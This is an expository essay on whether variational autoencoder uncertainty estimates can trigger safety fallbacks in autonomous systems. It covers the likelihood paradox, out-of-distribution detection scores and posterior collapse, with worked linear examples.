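# Can Latent-Variable Uncertainty Estimates Be Trusted for Safety Monitoring?

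## The claim that a latent model's uncertainty can serve as a safety alarm

A latent-variable model is a statistical model that explains each observed input x through a smaller set of unobserved quantities z, called latent variables. For pictures of handwritten digits, these might correspond to slant, stroke thickness and which digit is shown, though nobody labels them in advance. Given an input, the model computes a probability distribution over z, and the spread of that distribution is a measure of uncertainty. This section examines the proposal to use that spread as a safety alarm. When the spread is large, the system treats its interpretation of the input as unreliable and stops, slows down or refers the case to a person.

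### The variational autoencoder

The best-known model of this kind is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). It assumes that data arise in two steps. First, z is drawn from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. A neural network, the decoder, then turns z into a distribution over possible inputs, p(x|z).

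A monitor needs to work in the reverse direction and infer which values of z are plausible given x. Bayes' rule gives this posterior as p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x), but p(x) is an integral over every possible z, which can't feasibly be computed when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore train a second network, the encoder, to approximate the posterior. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent dimension. These define the approximate posterior q(z|x), a Gaussian whose dimensions are independent of one another. Kingma and Welling describe this form as a simplifying choice.

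Older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for every data point, whereas a VAE uses one encoder for all inputs and needs only a single pass through the network for each, as Kingma and Welling (2019) explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*. The uncertainty estimate is therefore fast enough to compute on every camera frame, but σ for a new input is also the output of a function fitted to other inputs.

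Training adjusts both networks to maximise a quantity called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its definition uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For any input,

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ).

Since the KL term cannot be negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the input. Raising the ELBO makes the data more probable under the model, brings the encoder's posterior closer to the exact one, or both. In practice, the two effects cannot be measured separately, because neither p(x) nor the exact posterior is computable. A model can therefore have a good ELBO even if its encoder's posterior is too wide or too narrow.

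Written in the form that training uses, the bound has two parts:

ELBO(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ),

where the average E runs over values of z from the encoder's posterior. The left-hand part is the reconstruction term. The algorithm takes a sample z = μ + σε, with ε standard Gaussian noise, decodes it, and scores how probable the original input is under the result. Noise in z usually spoils the reconstruction, so this term favours small σ. The KL term pulls the other way, towards the prior. For one Gaussian dimension it has a closed form:

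KL = ½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ).

When μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero and that dimension carries no information about the input. Narrowing σ to 0.1 raises the penalty to about 1.8, and also moving μ to 2 raises it to about 3.8. The penalties are summed over dimensions. Training narrows a dimension only where this improves reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty, so the learned σ is a compromise between the two terms. The objective sums only over training inputs and does not directly constrain σ for any others.

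Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, average σ over the latent dimensions to get a single score, which they call the posterior width. They also describe how a sound posterior should change with image contrast. At zero contrast the image holds no information, so the posterior should equal the prior. As contrast rises, the posterior should move away from the prior and its variance should shrink. The intuition behind the alarm, in its simplest form, is that the posterior is wider when the input holds less information.

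A VAE also yields other scores, which may disagree with the posterior's width. One is reconstruction error, the distance between the input and its decoded copy. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement-learning systems, warns that expressive autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, so the error is not a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. Another score is the KL term. Under the formula above, an input with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a high KL and a narrow posterior, while an input with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a KL of zero and a wider posterior. Alarms based on KL and on width would therefore rank these two inputs in opposite orders.

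### From a score to an alarm

A safety monitor scores each input or decision at run time and triggers a fallback when the score exceeds a threshold. The fallback may be calling a human operator or switching to a safe mode with reduced performance, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of such detectors for vehicles, robots and similar machines.

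A monitor can raise a false alarm by flagging an acceptable input, or miss a hazardous input by letting it through. Suppose it gives five acceptable inputs scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, and four hazardous inputs scores of 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.35 flags one of the five acceptable inputs, a false-alarm rate of 20%, and misses one of the four hazardous inputs, a miss rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.22 catches every hazardous input but doubles the false-alarm rate to 40%.

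Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random hazardous case scores above a random acceptable one. The nine inputs form twenty such pairs, and the hazard has the higher score in seventeen of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A value of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the monitor tends to flag acceptable inputs ahead of hazardous ones. Experiments on novelty detection usually count an input as "hazardous" just because it comes from another dataset, which may not match whether it is actually hazardous.

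The AUROC doesn't determine where to set the threshold or measure how much harm the errors cause. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers require a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%, instead of "a robust OOD detector". Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different source than the training data.

In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) trained a robot car's collision predictor in one building and tested it on recorded drives from another. The encoder maps a camera image to a distribution over z. The system draws several samples, decodes each into an image that resembles the training data, and predicts the time to collision from each image. The car requests human help when the mean prediction, minus a multiple of the standard deviation, falls below two seconds. With a VAE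 and an ensemble of predictors combined, the system averted 91.4% of crashes when the car drove itself half the time, and 64.0% when it drove itself 90% of the time. Both figures assume that human help always prevents the crash. The rule uses uncertainty about the time to collision, not about z alone, so the result supports a more elaborate monitor than a threshold on posterior width.

### Three things that go by the name of uncertainty

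Everyday talk of a model being "unsure" runs together three conditions, and a traffic-sign recogniser separates them.

Suppose a photograph of a common speed-limit sign is so blurred that the sign could read 30 or 80. More training images would not restore the missing digit, and the photograph is not unusual if the training set contained blurred signs. Uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous input like this is called aleatoric uncertainty.

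A model can also be uncertain about a sharp photograph of a sign if the sign belongs to the region where the car operates but appears in only a handful of training images. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data, so more data would help.

Finally, Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The image is sharp, and anyone who knows the sign can read it easily, but it comes from outside the distribution that produced the model's training data. Where the input comes from doesn't determine whether the model's output will look uncertain or confident.

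The distinction matters because the right response differs. If a sign is blurred, the car might wait for the next frame, but waiting will not help if the sign is unlike anything in the training set. Hodge and colleagues conclude that run-time monitors should be "multi-faceted". The literature does not label these kinds of uncertainty consistently. Hodge and colleagues include new kinds of object under epistemic uncertainty, while McAllister and colleagues keep a separate category, distributional uncertainty, arguing that it persists however large the training set grows.

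The width of a VAE's posterior expresses uncertainty about z for one input, with the weights of both networks held fixed. Expressing uncertainty about the weights requires a further posterior, which Kingma and Welling derive in an appendix to the 2013 paper but do not test. In theory, then, the width measures how ambiguous an input is, but the alarm uses it to detect unfamiliar inputs. Some newer variants add separate outputs for different kinds of uncertainty. One of them, *ELVAE* (2026), describes its separation as "operational rather than ontological", meaning that the quantities behave differently in experiments but do not each match one real-world source. The paper adds that its within-class ranking provides no uncertainty threshold that is comparable across classes, but a simple monitor needs a single threshold.

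### Where such estimates appear

The claim applies most directly to image perception. Catoni and colleagues study posterior width on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and natural images, and they list anticipating failures among the uses of a reliable width. This would be useful in medicine, where a wide posterior on a corrupted X-ray could be a signal to send the image back to a radiologist.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that steers a robot arm away from situations where its world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, is uncertain. Such a filter is needed because errors in the world model can carry over into the safety function learned from it, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out.

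Reward models, which predict which answers people prefer, are a third setting. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives each user a latent variable and uses its uncertainty to choose which questions to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives uncertain reward estimates less weight in training.

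*Uncertainty Quantification for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) reports a result that supports using latent uncertainty as an alarm. In an autoencoder test where images of the digit 0 were normal and images of the digit 7 were anomalous, mean uncertainty in the latent layer was 0.46 on normal inputs and 2.49 on anomalous ones, a ratio of 5.4. However, the latent layer is a Gaussian process, a model that compares each input with a set of learned reference points. When an input is far from all of these points, the variance necessarily returns to its prior value. A standard VAE's encoder has no term that forces this. The result therefore shows that latent uncertainty can signal novelty on an easy pair of digits when the architecture forces it to, but not whether it does so in an ordinary VAE.

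### The argument in five premises

The case for trusting posterior width as a safety alarm comes down to five premises.

1. The exact posterior widens on unfamiliar inputs. The thought is that a strange input lacks the features that would pin down z. Bayes' rule itself, though, contains no count of how often the model has met similar inputs.

2. The trained encoder's posterior responds to the input. An encoder that outputs nearly the same σ for everything gives a monitor nothing to threshold, however well the exact posterior behaves.

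3. The width is of the right size. If σ is 0.1 where the exact posterior has 0.5, any rule that reads it as a margin of error is five times too confident.

4. Unfamiliar inputs are the ones to stop. McAllister and colleagues give the standard counterexample: a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may drive perfectly well under a black one, and a novelty detector would still object to every frame. The converse worries safety engineers more, since a dangerous input can look entirely ordinary.

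5. Error rates measured before deployment hold in use. Developers choose the threshold on data they already have, while the inputs that matter most are those they did not collect.

Some monitors don't need every premise. An encoder's width might happen to rise on foreign inputs even though the exact posterior stays narrow. The alarm would then work without premise 1, but only experiments could show that it does. A monitor that only ranks inputs and sets its threshold from past scores can tolerate a width that is wrong by a constant factor, so it depends less on premise 3 than a rule like the robot car's, which subtracts a multiple of σ from a time in seconds. Premises 4 and 5 are harder to avoid. They concern the hazards and the deployment environment, so improving the encoder alone cannot make them true.

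## What posterior width measures, and why density is a different question

According to premise 1, the exact posterior widens when an input is unfamiliar. A fair test requires a model whose posterior has an exact formula, so that a badly trained encoder can't be the cause of the result. Probabilistic principal component analysis (pPCA), a linear relative of the VAE, is such a model.

### Exact inference in a linear model

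pPCA keeps the VAE's standard Gaussian prior on z but replaces the decoder network with a matrix W. It assumes that x = Wz + μ + noise, where μ is the mean input and the noise is Gaussian with variance s² in every direction. Up to a constant, the log-posterior is the log-prior plus the log-likelihood:

log p(z|x) = −½ zᵀz − ‖x − μ − Wz‖² / (2s²) + constant.

Expanding the square produces a term in x alone, which joins the constant, a term linear in z, and a term quadratic in z. Together with the prior, the quadratic part is −½ zᵀ(I + WᵀW/s²)z, and x does not appear in it. The quadratic part of a Gaussian's logarithm fixes its covariance, while the linear part only helps to fix the mean. With M = WᵀW + s²I, the posterior is therefore

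p(z|x) = N( M⁻¹Wᵀ(x − μ), s²M⁻¹ ).

The input shifts the centre of this distribution and has no effect on its width.

This result also applies to trained encoders. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) study a VAE with a linear decoder and a linear encoder that uses the same variances for every input. They prove that these shared variances are enough to reach the best possible model. At that optimum, the ELBO equals log p(x) and the encoder's posterior equals the exact one, so even a perfect encoder for this model gives every input the same posterior width.

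A small example has one latent variable, z ~ N(0, 1), and two measurements, x = (2z, 0) plus noise of variance 1 in each. M = 2² + 1 = 5, so the posterior variance is 1/5 = 0.2 and the posterior mean is 0.4 times the first measurement. The second measurement is pure noise, so it doesn't affect the posterior. Averaged over z, the inputs have mean zero and covariance diag(5, 1), so the squared distance of an input from the centre of the data is x₁²/5 + x₂². The log-density falls from its value at the centre by half this squared distance. Inputs drawn from the model have an average squared distance of 2.

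| Input x | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | KL from the prior | Squared reconstruction error | Squared distance under p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| (50, 0) | 20 | 0.2 | 200.4 | 100 | 500 |
| (0, 50) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The last input, (0, 50), lies fifty standard deviations from anything the model would produce, yet its posterior mean is 0, the most typical code. An alarm on posterior width cannot distinguish the three inputs. An alarm on the KL term flags (50, 0) but ranks (0, 50) as the most ordinary of the three.

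### When the exact width does change

With a nonlinear decoder, the exact width can depend on x. For one latent variable, a decoder f and an input close to the decoder's output, the posterior variance is roughly 1 / (1 + f′(z)²/s²), where f′(z) is the slope of the decoder at the inferred code. A slope of 2 with a noise variance of 1 gives 0.2, as before. Where the decoder is flatter, with a slope of 0.5, the variance rises to 0.8. The width can also depend on x because the noise differs between inputs. If the model assigns a particular measurement a noise variance of 16, a slope of 2 also gives 0.8.

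In both cases the posterior widens because many values of z would have produced nearly the same input. This ambiguity is aleatoric uncertainty, as with the blurred speed-limit sign. The ideal that Catoni and colleagues set for image contrast also concerns ambiguity, since a faint image depends only weakly on z. The input's familiarity affects the posterior's width only through what the decoder learned from the training set.

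Posterior width can even shrink as inputs become less likely under the model. Suppose z is an angle with a uniform prior, and the decoder places the input on a circle of radius 2 with unit noise. For an input at distance R from the centre, in direction θ, the exact posterior is proportional to exp(2R cos(z − θ)). An ordinary input at R = 2 leaves the angle uncertain by about 30 degrees. At R = 50, where the model almost never generates inputs, the uncertainty is only about 6 degrees, because noise of a fixed size has less effect on the direction of a distant point. Any width threshold that accepts the ordinary input would therefore accept this one too.

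So premise 1 fails even with perfect inference, and it can fail in the wrong direction.

### The likelihood paradox

Instead of posterior width, a monitor could use the model's likelihood or its reconstruction error, both of which reveal the two strange inputs in the table. Christopher Bishop proposed density-based novelty detection for neural networks in 1994. For a long time the principle seemed sound, and the problem seemed to be the engineering one of estimating densities for images.

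Deep generative models solved much of that engineering problem, but the principle itself proved unreliable. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A flow is an invertible network that computes log p(x) exactly, rather than a bound on it. They then scored SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that the model had not been trained on, in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the house numbers' log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher on average.

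The same happened with a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested on MNIST's handwritten digits (2.958 against 1.833). It also happened with VAEs and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Stopping the training early did not help. The effect runs in only one direction. A model trained on house numbers does not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. Researchers now call this effect the likelihood paradox.

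*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) shows that a VAE's likelihood can be worse than chance at detecting images from outside its training distribution. Likelihood from a VAE trained on clothing detects digits with an AUROC of 0.201. Likelihood from a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 detects house numbers with an AUROC of 0.193 and MNIST digits with 0.008. In almost every pair of one CIFAR-10 image and one MNIST digit, the CIFAR-10 model gives the digit the higher likelihood.

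Reconstruction error is not a reliable alternative. In the linear example, the decoder can only produce points on a line, so it cannot reproduce (0, 50). A deep decoder is not restricted in this way, and Xiao and colleagues found that their VAEs reconstructed digits and house numbers surprisingly well. When McAllister and colleagues used reconstruction error to decide when the robot car should ask for help, it gave a poor trade-off between safety and autonomy.

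It is less clear how far the paradox extends beyond images. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on the genomes of known bacteria and tested it on newly discovered classes. Likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.626, which is weak but better than chance, so the ranking was not reversed. The title of a recent paper, *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), implies that the paradox is rare in tabular data. It may therefore be less of a risk for a monitor that uses a dozen sensor readings than for one that uses camera images.

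### Why foreign inputs can look probable

Part of the explanation is simple geometry. In the two-measurement model, a foreign source that always emits (0, 0) has a squared distance of zero, so each of its outputs has a higher density than any training input. Nalisnick and colleagues show that something similar happens with real images. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them: in the three colour channels the variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Expanding the log-density around the shared mean gives

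average log p(foreign) − average log p(training) ≈ ½ Tr( H (Σ_foreign − Σ_training) ),

where the Σ are the covariances of the two datasets and H is the curvature of the log-density. If the density has a peak at the mean, H is negative, and the dataset with less variance comes out ahead. House numbers "sit inside" the photographs.

Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion crude, but they could check its predictions. Greying an image, which shrinks its variance, should raise its likelihood, and it does. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. For flows that change volume by the same factor everywhere, the sign of the difference in likelihood between datasets does not depend on the weights, which suggests that averaging several models would not help. Averaging five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged.

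Ren and colleagues split an input into background and meaningful content, and point out that the background can dominate the likelihood. In their genome data, this background was GC-content, the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and strongly affects the likelihood, although it is a weak indicator of whether a sequence has the patterns of a known class.

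Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, found the same imbalance inside a VAE with several layers of latent variables. They trained one such model on clothing and another on digits, showed both the same images, and correlated their features layer by layer. Features in the early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges, correlated strongly between the two models, and the correlation weakened in later layers. Digits are made of edges that a clothing model already handles well. On this account, the clothing model's high likelihood for digits is not a malfunction, and Havtorn and colleagues call it "both expected and desirable".

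Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue instead that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well and training keeps only one of them, so its likelihoods away from the data are arbitrary. This is surely part of the explanation for large networks, but it cannot be all of it, because the (0, 0) example involves no estimated weights. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, also cite earlier demonstrations that the paradox can arise when the model has learned the training density perfectly.

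### Repairs and how well they work on VAEs

Most repairs keep the generative model and change the score. Ren and colleagues train a second, "background" model on corrupted copies of the training data, usually with 10–20% of the values replaced at random. The corruption destroys meaningful patterns but leaves the overall statistics roughly intact. Their score subtracts the background model's log-likelihood from the main model's, which cancels whatever both models capture equally well. A related repair replaces the background model with a file compressor such as PNG, on the reasoning that an image's simplicity raises its likelihood.

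Xiao and colleagues designed likelihood regret for VAEs. It starts with the trained encoder's posterior for one input, freezes the decoder, and adjusts the posterior by gradient steps to raise the ELBO for that input alone. The regret is the size of the improvement. It should be small for familiar inputs, where the encoder should already be close to its best, and larger for unfamiliar ones. Xiao and colleagues tested all these scores on the same VAEs, and a selection of their AUROC values shows how unevenly the repairs work. The first results column is for the VAE trained on clothing, and the others are for the VAE trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a large collection of photographs.

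| Score | MNIST digits | SVHN | LSUN | Random noise | Constant colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.201 | 0.193 | 0.494 | 1 | 0.258 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.924 | 0.265 | 0.632 | 1 | 0.470 |
| Complexity correction (PNG) | 0.946 | 0.912 | 0.624 | 0.032 | 1 |
| Likelihood regret | 0.988 | 0.875 | 0.691 | 0.994 | 0.974 |

The likelihood ratio, which its inventors had tested on other kinds of model, fails on house numbers with a VAE. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the VAE's bottleneck smooths out the background pixels on which the comparison relies. The complexity correction works on house numbers but fails on random noise, which humans would find the easiest to spot. Noise is hard to compress, so the correction raises its adjusted likelihood a lot, and the VAE's original likelihood for noise isn't low enough to offset this. The likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and noise is only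 1.86 bits per dimension for the VAE, compared with 5.33 for Glow.

Regret doesn't fail in that way, and it takes less than 0.3 seconds per image, though that is slow for a camera. Xiao and colleagues describe it as effective on every task, which is generous given its AUROC of 0.691 on LSUN. At that level, a random LSUN photograph scores below a random CIFAR-10 image almost a third of the time. They attribute this to similar textures in the two datasets. A deployed monitor is more likely to face unfamiliar photographs than random noise.

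Regret detects foreign inputs through the encoder's errors on them. In the linear model with a perfect encoder, no adjustment can improve the posterior, so the regret is zero for (0.5, 0), (50, 0) and (0, 50) alike. Regret can work very well in practice, but an encoder that generalised to foreign inputs would weaken the signal.

Havtorn and colleagues avoid the optimisation for each input. They compute the ELBO twice, the second time letting the upper latent layers predict the lower ones instead of inferring the lower ones from the image. For a familiar image, the upper layers carry enough information that little changes. For a foreign image that the model had represented through edges and textures, the reconstruction drifts towards the training data and the bound drops. The drift is milder for faces from the training distribution, where unusual sunglasses become ordinary glasses and then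 vanish. The score is the difference between the two bounds. Because log p(x) appears in both, it cancels, and the score compares distributions over the latent variables. Havtorn and colleagues reported the best results of the time across the known failure cases.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's Bayesian VAE score uses uncertainty about the decoder's weights, not the width of the posterior over z. They draw a set of M plausible decoders, compute the input's likelihood under each, and rescale these likelihoods to values w that sum to one. The score is 1/Σw². If five decoders give the input the same likelihood, the score is 5. If one decoder accounts for nearly all the likelihood, the score is close to 1 and the input is flagged. Averaging the likelihoods did not help Nalisnick and colleagues, but this score uses the disagreement between decoders instead. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi,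 2018), which reported the paradox independently, had already combined density with uncertainty across an ensemble. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato report a significant improvement over earlier detectors on common benchmarks.

Recent work has added new scores but has not solved the problem. In his Delft doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Glazunov (2025) obtained promising results with Bayesian VAEs on several benchmarks. He found that foreign inputs tend to land in "holes", regions of the latent space that familiar inputs leave empty, and built new scores on this finding. Adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network, also drifted towards the holes. He observed this tendency in the encoders he trained, but it need not hold for other models. In the linear model, exact inference maps (0, 50) to the densest point in the latent space. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric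 for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still starts from the paradox. It criticises the earlier fixes for all reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers, but its own method judges inputs in batches, while a monitor usually has to judge a single input.

### Why a perfect density would not be enough

Suppose that someone did learn p(x), the density of familiar inputs, without any error. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this would still not settle whether a given x came from elsewhere. Let q(x) be the density of foreign inputs and π the share of inputs that are foreign. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

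P(foreign | x) / P(familiar | x) = [ π / (1 − π) ] × [ q(x) / p(x) ].

A density model supplies p(x) and nothing about q(x), so it leaves the ratio open.

In their example, familiar inputs come from p = N(0, 1) and foreign ones from q = N(2, 1). The points x = 2 and x = −2 have the same density under p, but q(x)/p(x) is about 7.4 at the first and 0.0025 at the second. If familiar and foreign inputs are equally common, x = 2 is probably foreign and x = −2 is almost certainly familiar. Flagging low-density inputs gives both points the same score and reaches an AUROC of about 0.86. Li and colleagues point out that a worse density model detects foreign inputs better here. If the model's mean is shifted far to the left, its density falls as x rises, which is the right ranking for this problem. The AUROC rises to 0.92, the best any score can achieve in this example. If the foreign inputs came from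 N(−2, 1) instead, the same shifted model would score 0.08. Without some idea of q, we can't know which way to shift the mean.

Density also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose two readings, 1 and 4, have densities of 0.3 and 0.1. Recording the logarithm of the reading instead multiplies each density by the reading itself, giving 0.3 and 0.4, so the order flips. A monitor that flags the reading with the lower density would then flag 1 instead of 4. The odds don't change, because the extra factor cancels in the ratio q(x)/p(x).

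One response is to test whether an input is typical instead of whether it is probable. When d is large, nearly all draws from a d-dimensional standard Gaussian lie about √d from the origin. The origin has the highest density, but draws almost never land near it. A test on distance from the origin would therefore flag it. Li and colleagues reply that someone has to choose which feature to test. A test on the average of the coordinates would miss the origin, because that average is near zero for typical draws too. Havtorn and colleagues also note that an earlier typicality test needs a batch of inputs from the same source.

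The choice of detail matters in the same way. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns breed frequencies accurately will rate any dog far more suspicious than any cat. That precision is harmful if the goal is to detect animals of other species.

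Experiments with image models support the argument. Li and colleagues compared flow models of different sizes trained on celebrity faces. The worst models were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but past a certain point, detection declined as the likelihood on faces improved. A diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, did reasonably well at flagging photographs of plants and animals from outside its training set but failed badly on photographs of textures.

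The corrections that subtract a second likelihood are therefore guesses about q. Using a background model means assuming that foreign inputs look like corrupted training data, and using a compressor means assuming that they follow the general statistics of compressible images. Random noise doesn't follow those statistics, and the compressor correction fails on it. When Ren and colleagues have a sample of foreign data, they tune their corruption rate on it, making sure that sample differs from the final test data. For a safety monitor, guessing q means predicting what will go wrong in use.

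## Posterior collapse, when the latent code stops responding to the input

Premise 2 requires the encoder's posterior to respond to the input. VAEs often fail this requirement through posterior collapse, in which the posterior for a latent dimension stays at the prior whatever the input. In full collapse, this happens to every dimension, so the code holds no information about the input. Selective collapse, which affects only some dimensions, is more common.

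*Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) distinguishes active, passive and mixed latent dimensions. An active dimension has an average σ well below 1. A passive dimension has collapsed, so its σ stays near 1 and its mean stays near 0 across inputs. A mixed dimension is active for some inputs and passive for others. In a model of handwritten digits, for instance, one dimension might encode the crossbar of a 7 and stay at the prior for every 0.

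An alarm on posterior width relies heavily on mixed dimensions, because their σ varies with the input between a small value and 1. An active dimension may not help the alarm, since its mean can respond to the input while its σ stays fixed at, say, 0.2.

### When the best possible model ignores a direction

Collapse can happen without any fault in training, and the linear model from the previous section shows why. Take one direction in the data, such as a principal component, along which the inputs have variance λ. The model explains it as x = wz + noise, with the noise variance fixed at s², so it expects a total variance of v = w² + s². Up to a constant, the average log-likelihood is

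−½ ( ln v + λ/v ),

which rises until v = λ and falls after that. If λ is greater than s², the best choice is w² = λ − s². If λ is smaller than s², then v is already too large at w = 0, and any use of z makes the fit worse. The best decoder ignores z, and the exact posterior equals the prior.

For a direction that the model does use, the posterior variance is s²/(w² + s²) = s²/λ. The posterior mean is wx/λ, and its variance over the data is w²/λ = 1 − s²/λ. Substituting both into the closed form for the KL term gives its average over the data:

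½ ( 1 − s²/λ + s²/λ − 1 − ln(s²/λ) ) = ½ ln(λ/s²).

Suppose the data have three principal directions with variances of 4, 1.5 and 0.5, and the noise variance is 1.

| Data variance λ | w² | Posterior variance | Variance of the posterior mean | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third direction has collapsed. If the noise variance is 5, it exceeds all three data variances and the whole model collapses, with every posterior variance at 1 and every KL at 0. Developers may set the noise variance s² without noticing, because training on half the squared error amounts to fixing it at 1 whatever the units of the data. Recording a length in metres instead of centimetres then divides its variance λ by 10,000, which can push a useful direction below the threshold.

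As s² rises towards λ, the KL shrinks smoothly to zero with a slope of −1/(2s²). At the threshold, the slope jumps to zero and stays there. Physicists associate such kinks with phase transitions, like the freezing of water, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to nonlinear networks in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. They find that the fully collapsed state is stable, meaning that slight changes to the encoder and decoder lower the ELBO, when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the leading principal component. If a weight β multiplies the KL term, βs² replaces s².

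Three experiments supported this prediction. On synthetic Gaussian data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, all latent variances reached 1 once the noise variance reached 1. The second experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs, reduced to 8 × 8 greyscale pixels and normalised, and had a predicted threshold of 23.78. The third used convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, with s² fixed at 1 while β was raised, and had a predicted threshold of 22.15. In both image experiments, the KL vanished at about the predicted threshold.

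The criterion can therefore be checked before training with little compute, but it tests only local stability. When collapse is stable, small steps cannot escape it, but a better solution may exist further away. The derivation also treats the data as Gaussian, and the criterion covers only full collapse. Li and colleagues leave the dimension-by-dimension version to future work, although in their plots, latent variances appear to reach 1 one after another, as they do in the linear model.

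### Rival explanations

In the threshold explanation, the objective and the data cause collapse. Other researchers attribute it to the training process, the decoder or the definition of the model, and each explanation suggests a different fix.

The training explanation is that the encoder's early codes are close to random, so the decoder learns to ignore them, and the KL term then pulls the encoder to the prior before its codes become useful. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) proposed updating the encoder more aggressively than the decoder to keep it from lagging behind. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) tested this remedy. It raised the share of active dimensions from 13% to 16% on Fashion-MNIST, from 16% to 19% on MNIST and from 47% to 63% on photographs of celebrities, but left it at 6% on Omniglot, a set of handwritten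 characters. Lag may therefore explain some of the collapse on faces but explains little of it on the simpler images.

A second explanation for collapse is that the decoder is too expressive. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) compares the two forces on σ during training. The KL term pulls σ towards 1 with strength 1/σ − σ, which is 0.21 at σ = 0.9 and shrinks roughly in proportion to the remaining distance. The reconstruction term pushes σ away from 1, but if this force fades faster than the KL term's as σ approaches 1, a dimension that gets close to the prior will stay there. Autoregressive decoders are especially prone to this because they predict each pixel from the pixels before it, so they lose little when z becomes noisy. An expressive decoder isn't necessary for collapse, however, since the linear decoder above also collapses.

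Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021) attribute posterior collapse to non-identifiability. If the fitted decoder produces the same distribution of outputs for every z, the data carry no information about z, and the posterior equals the prior. Better inference cannot help, because the exact posterior has itself collapsed. The remedy is a decoder that maps different codes to different outputs. Song and colleagues show that if such a decoder stretches every small step in latent space by a factor of at least κ, the KL divergence from the prior is at least about (C/2) ln(1 + κ²/s²), where C is the number of latent dimensions. For one linear dimension with κ = w, this is ½ ln(λ/s²), the same value as in the table.

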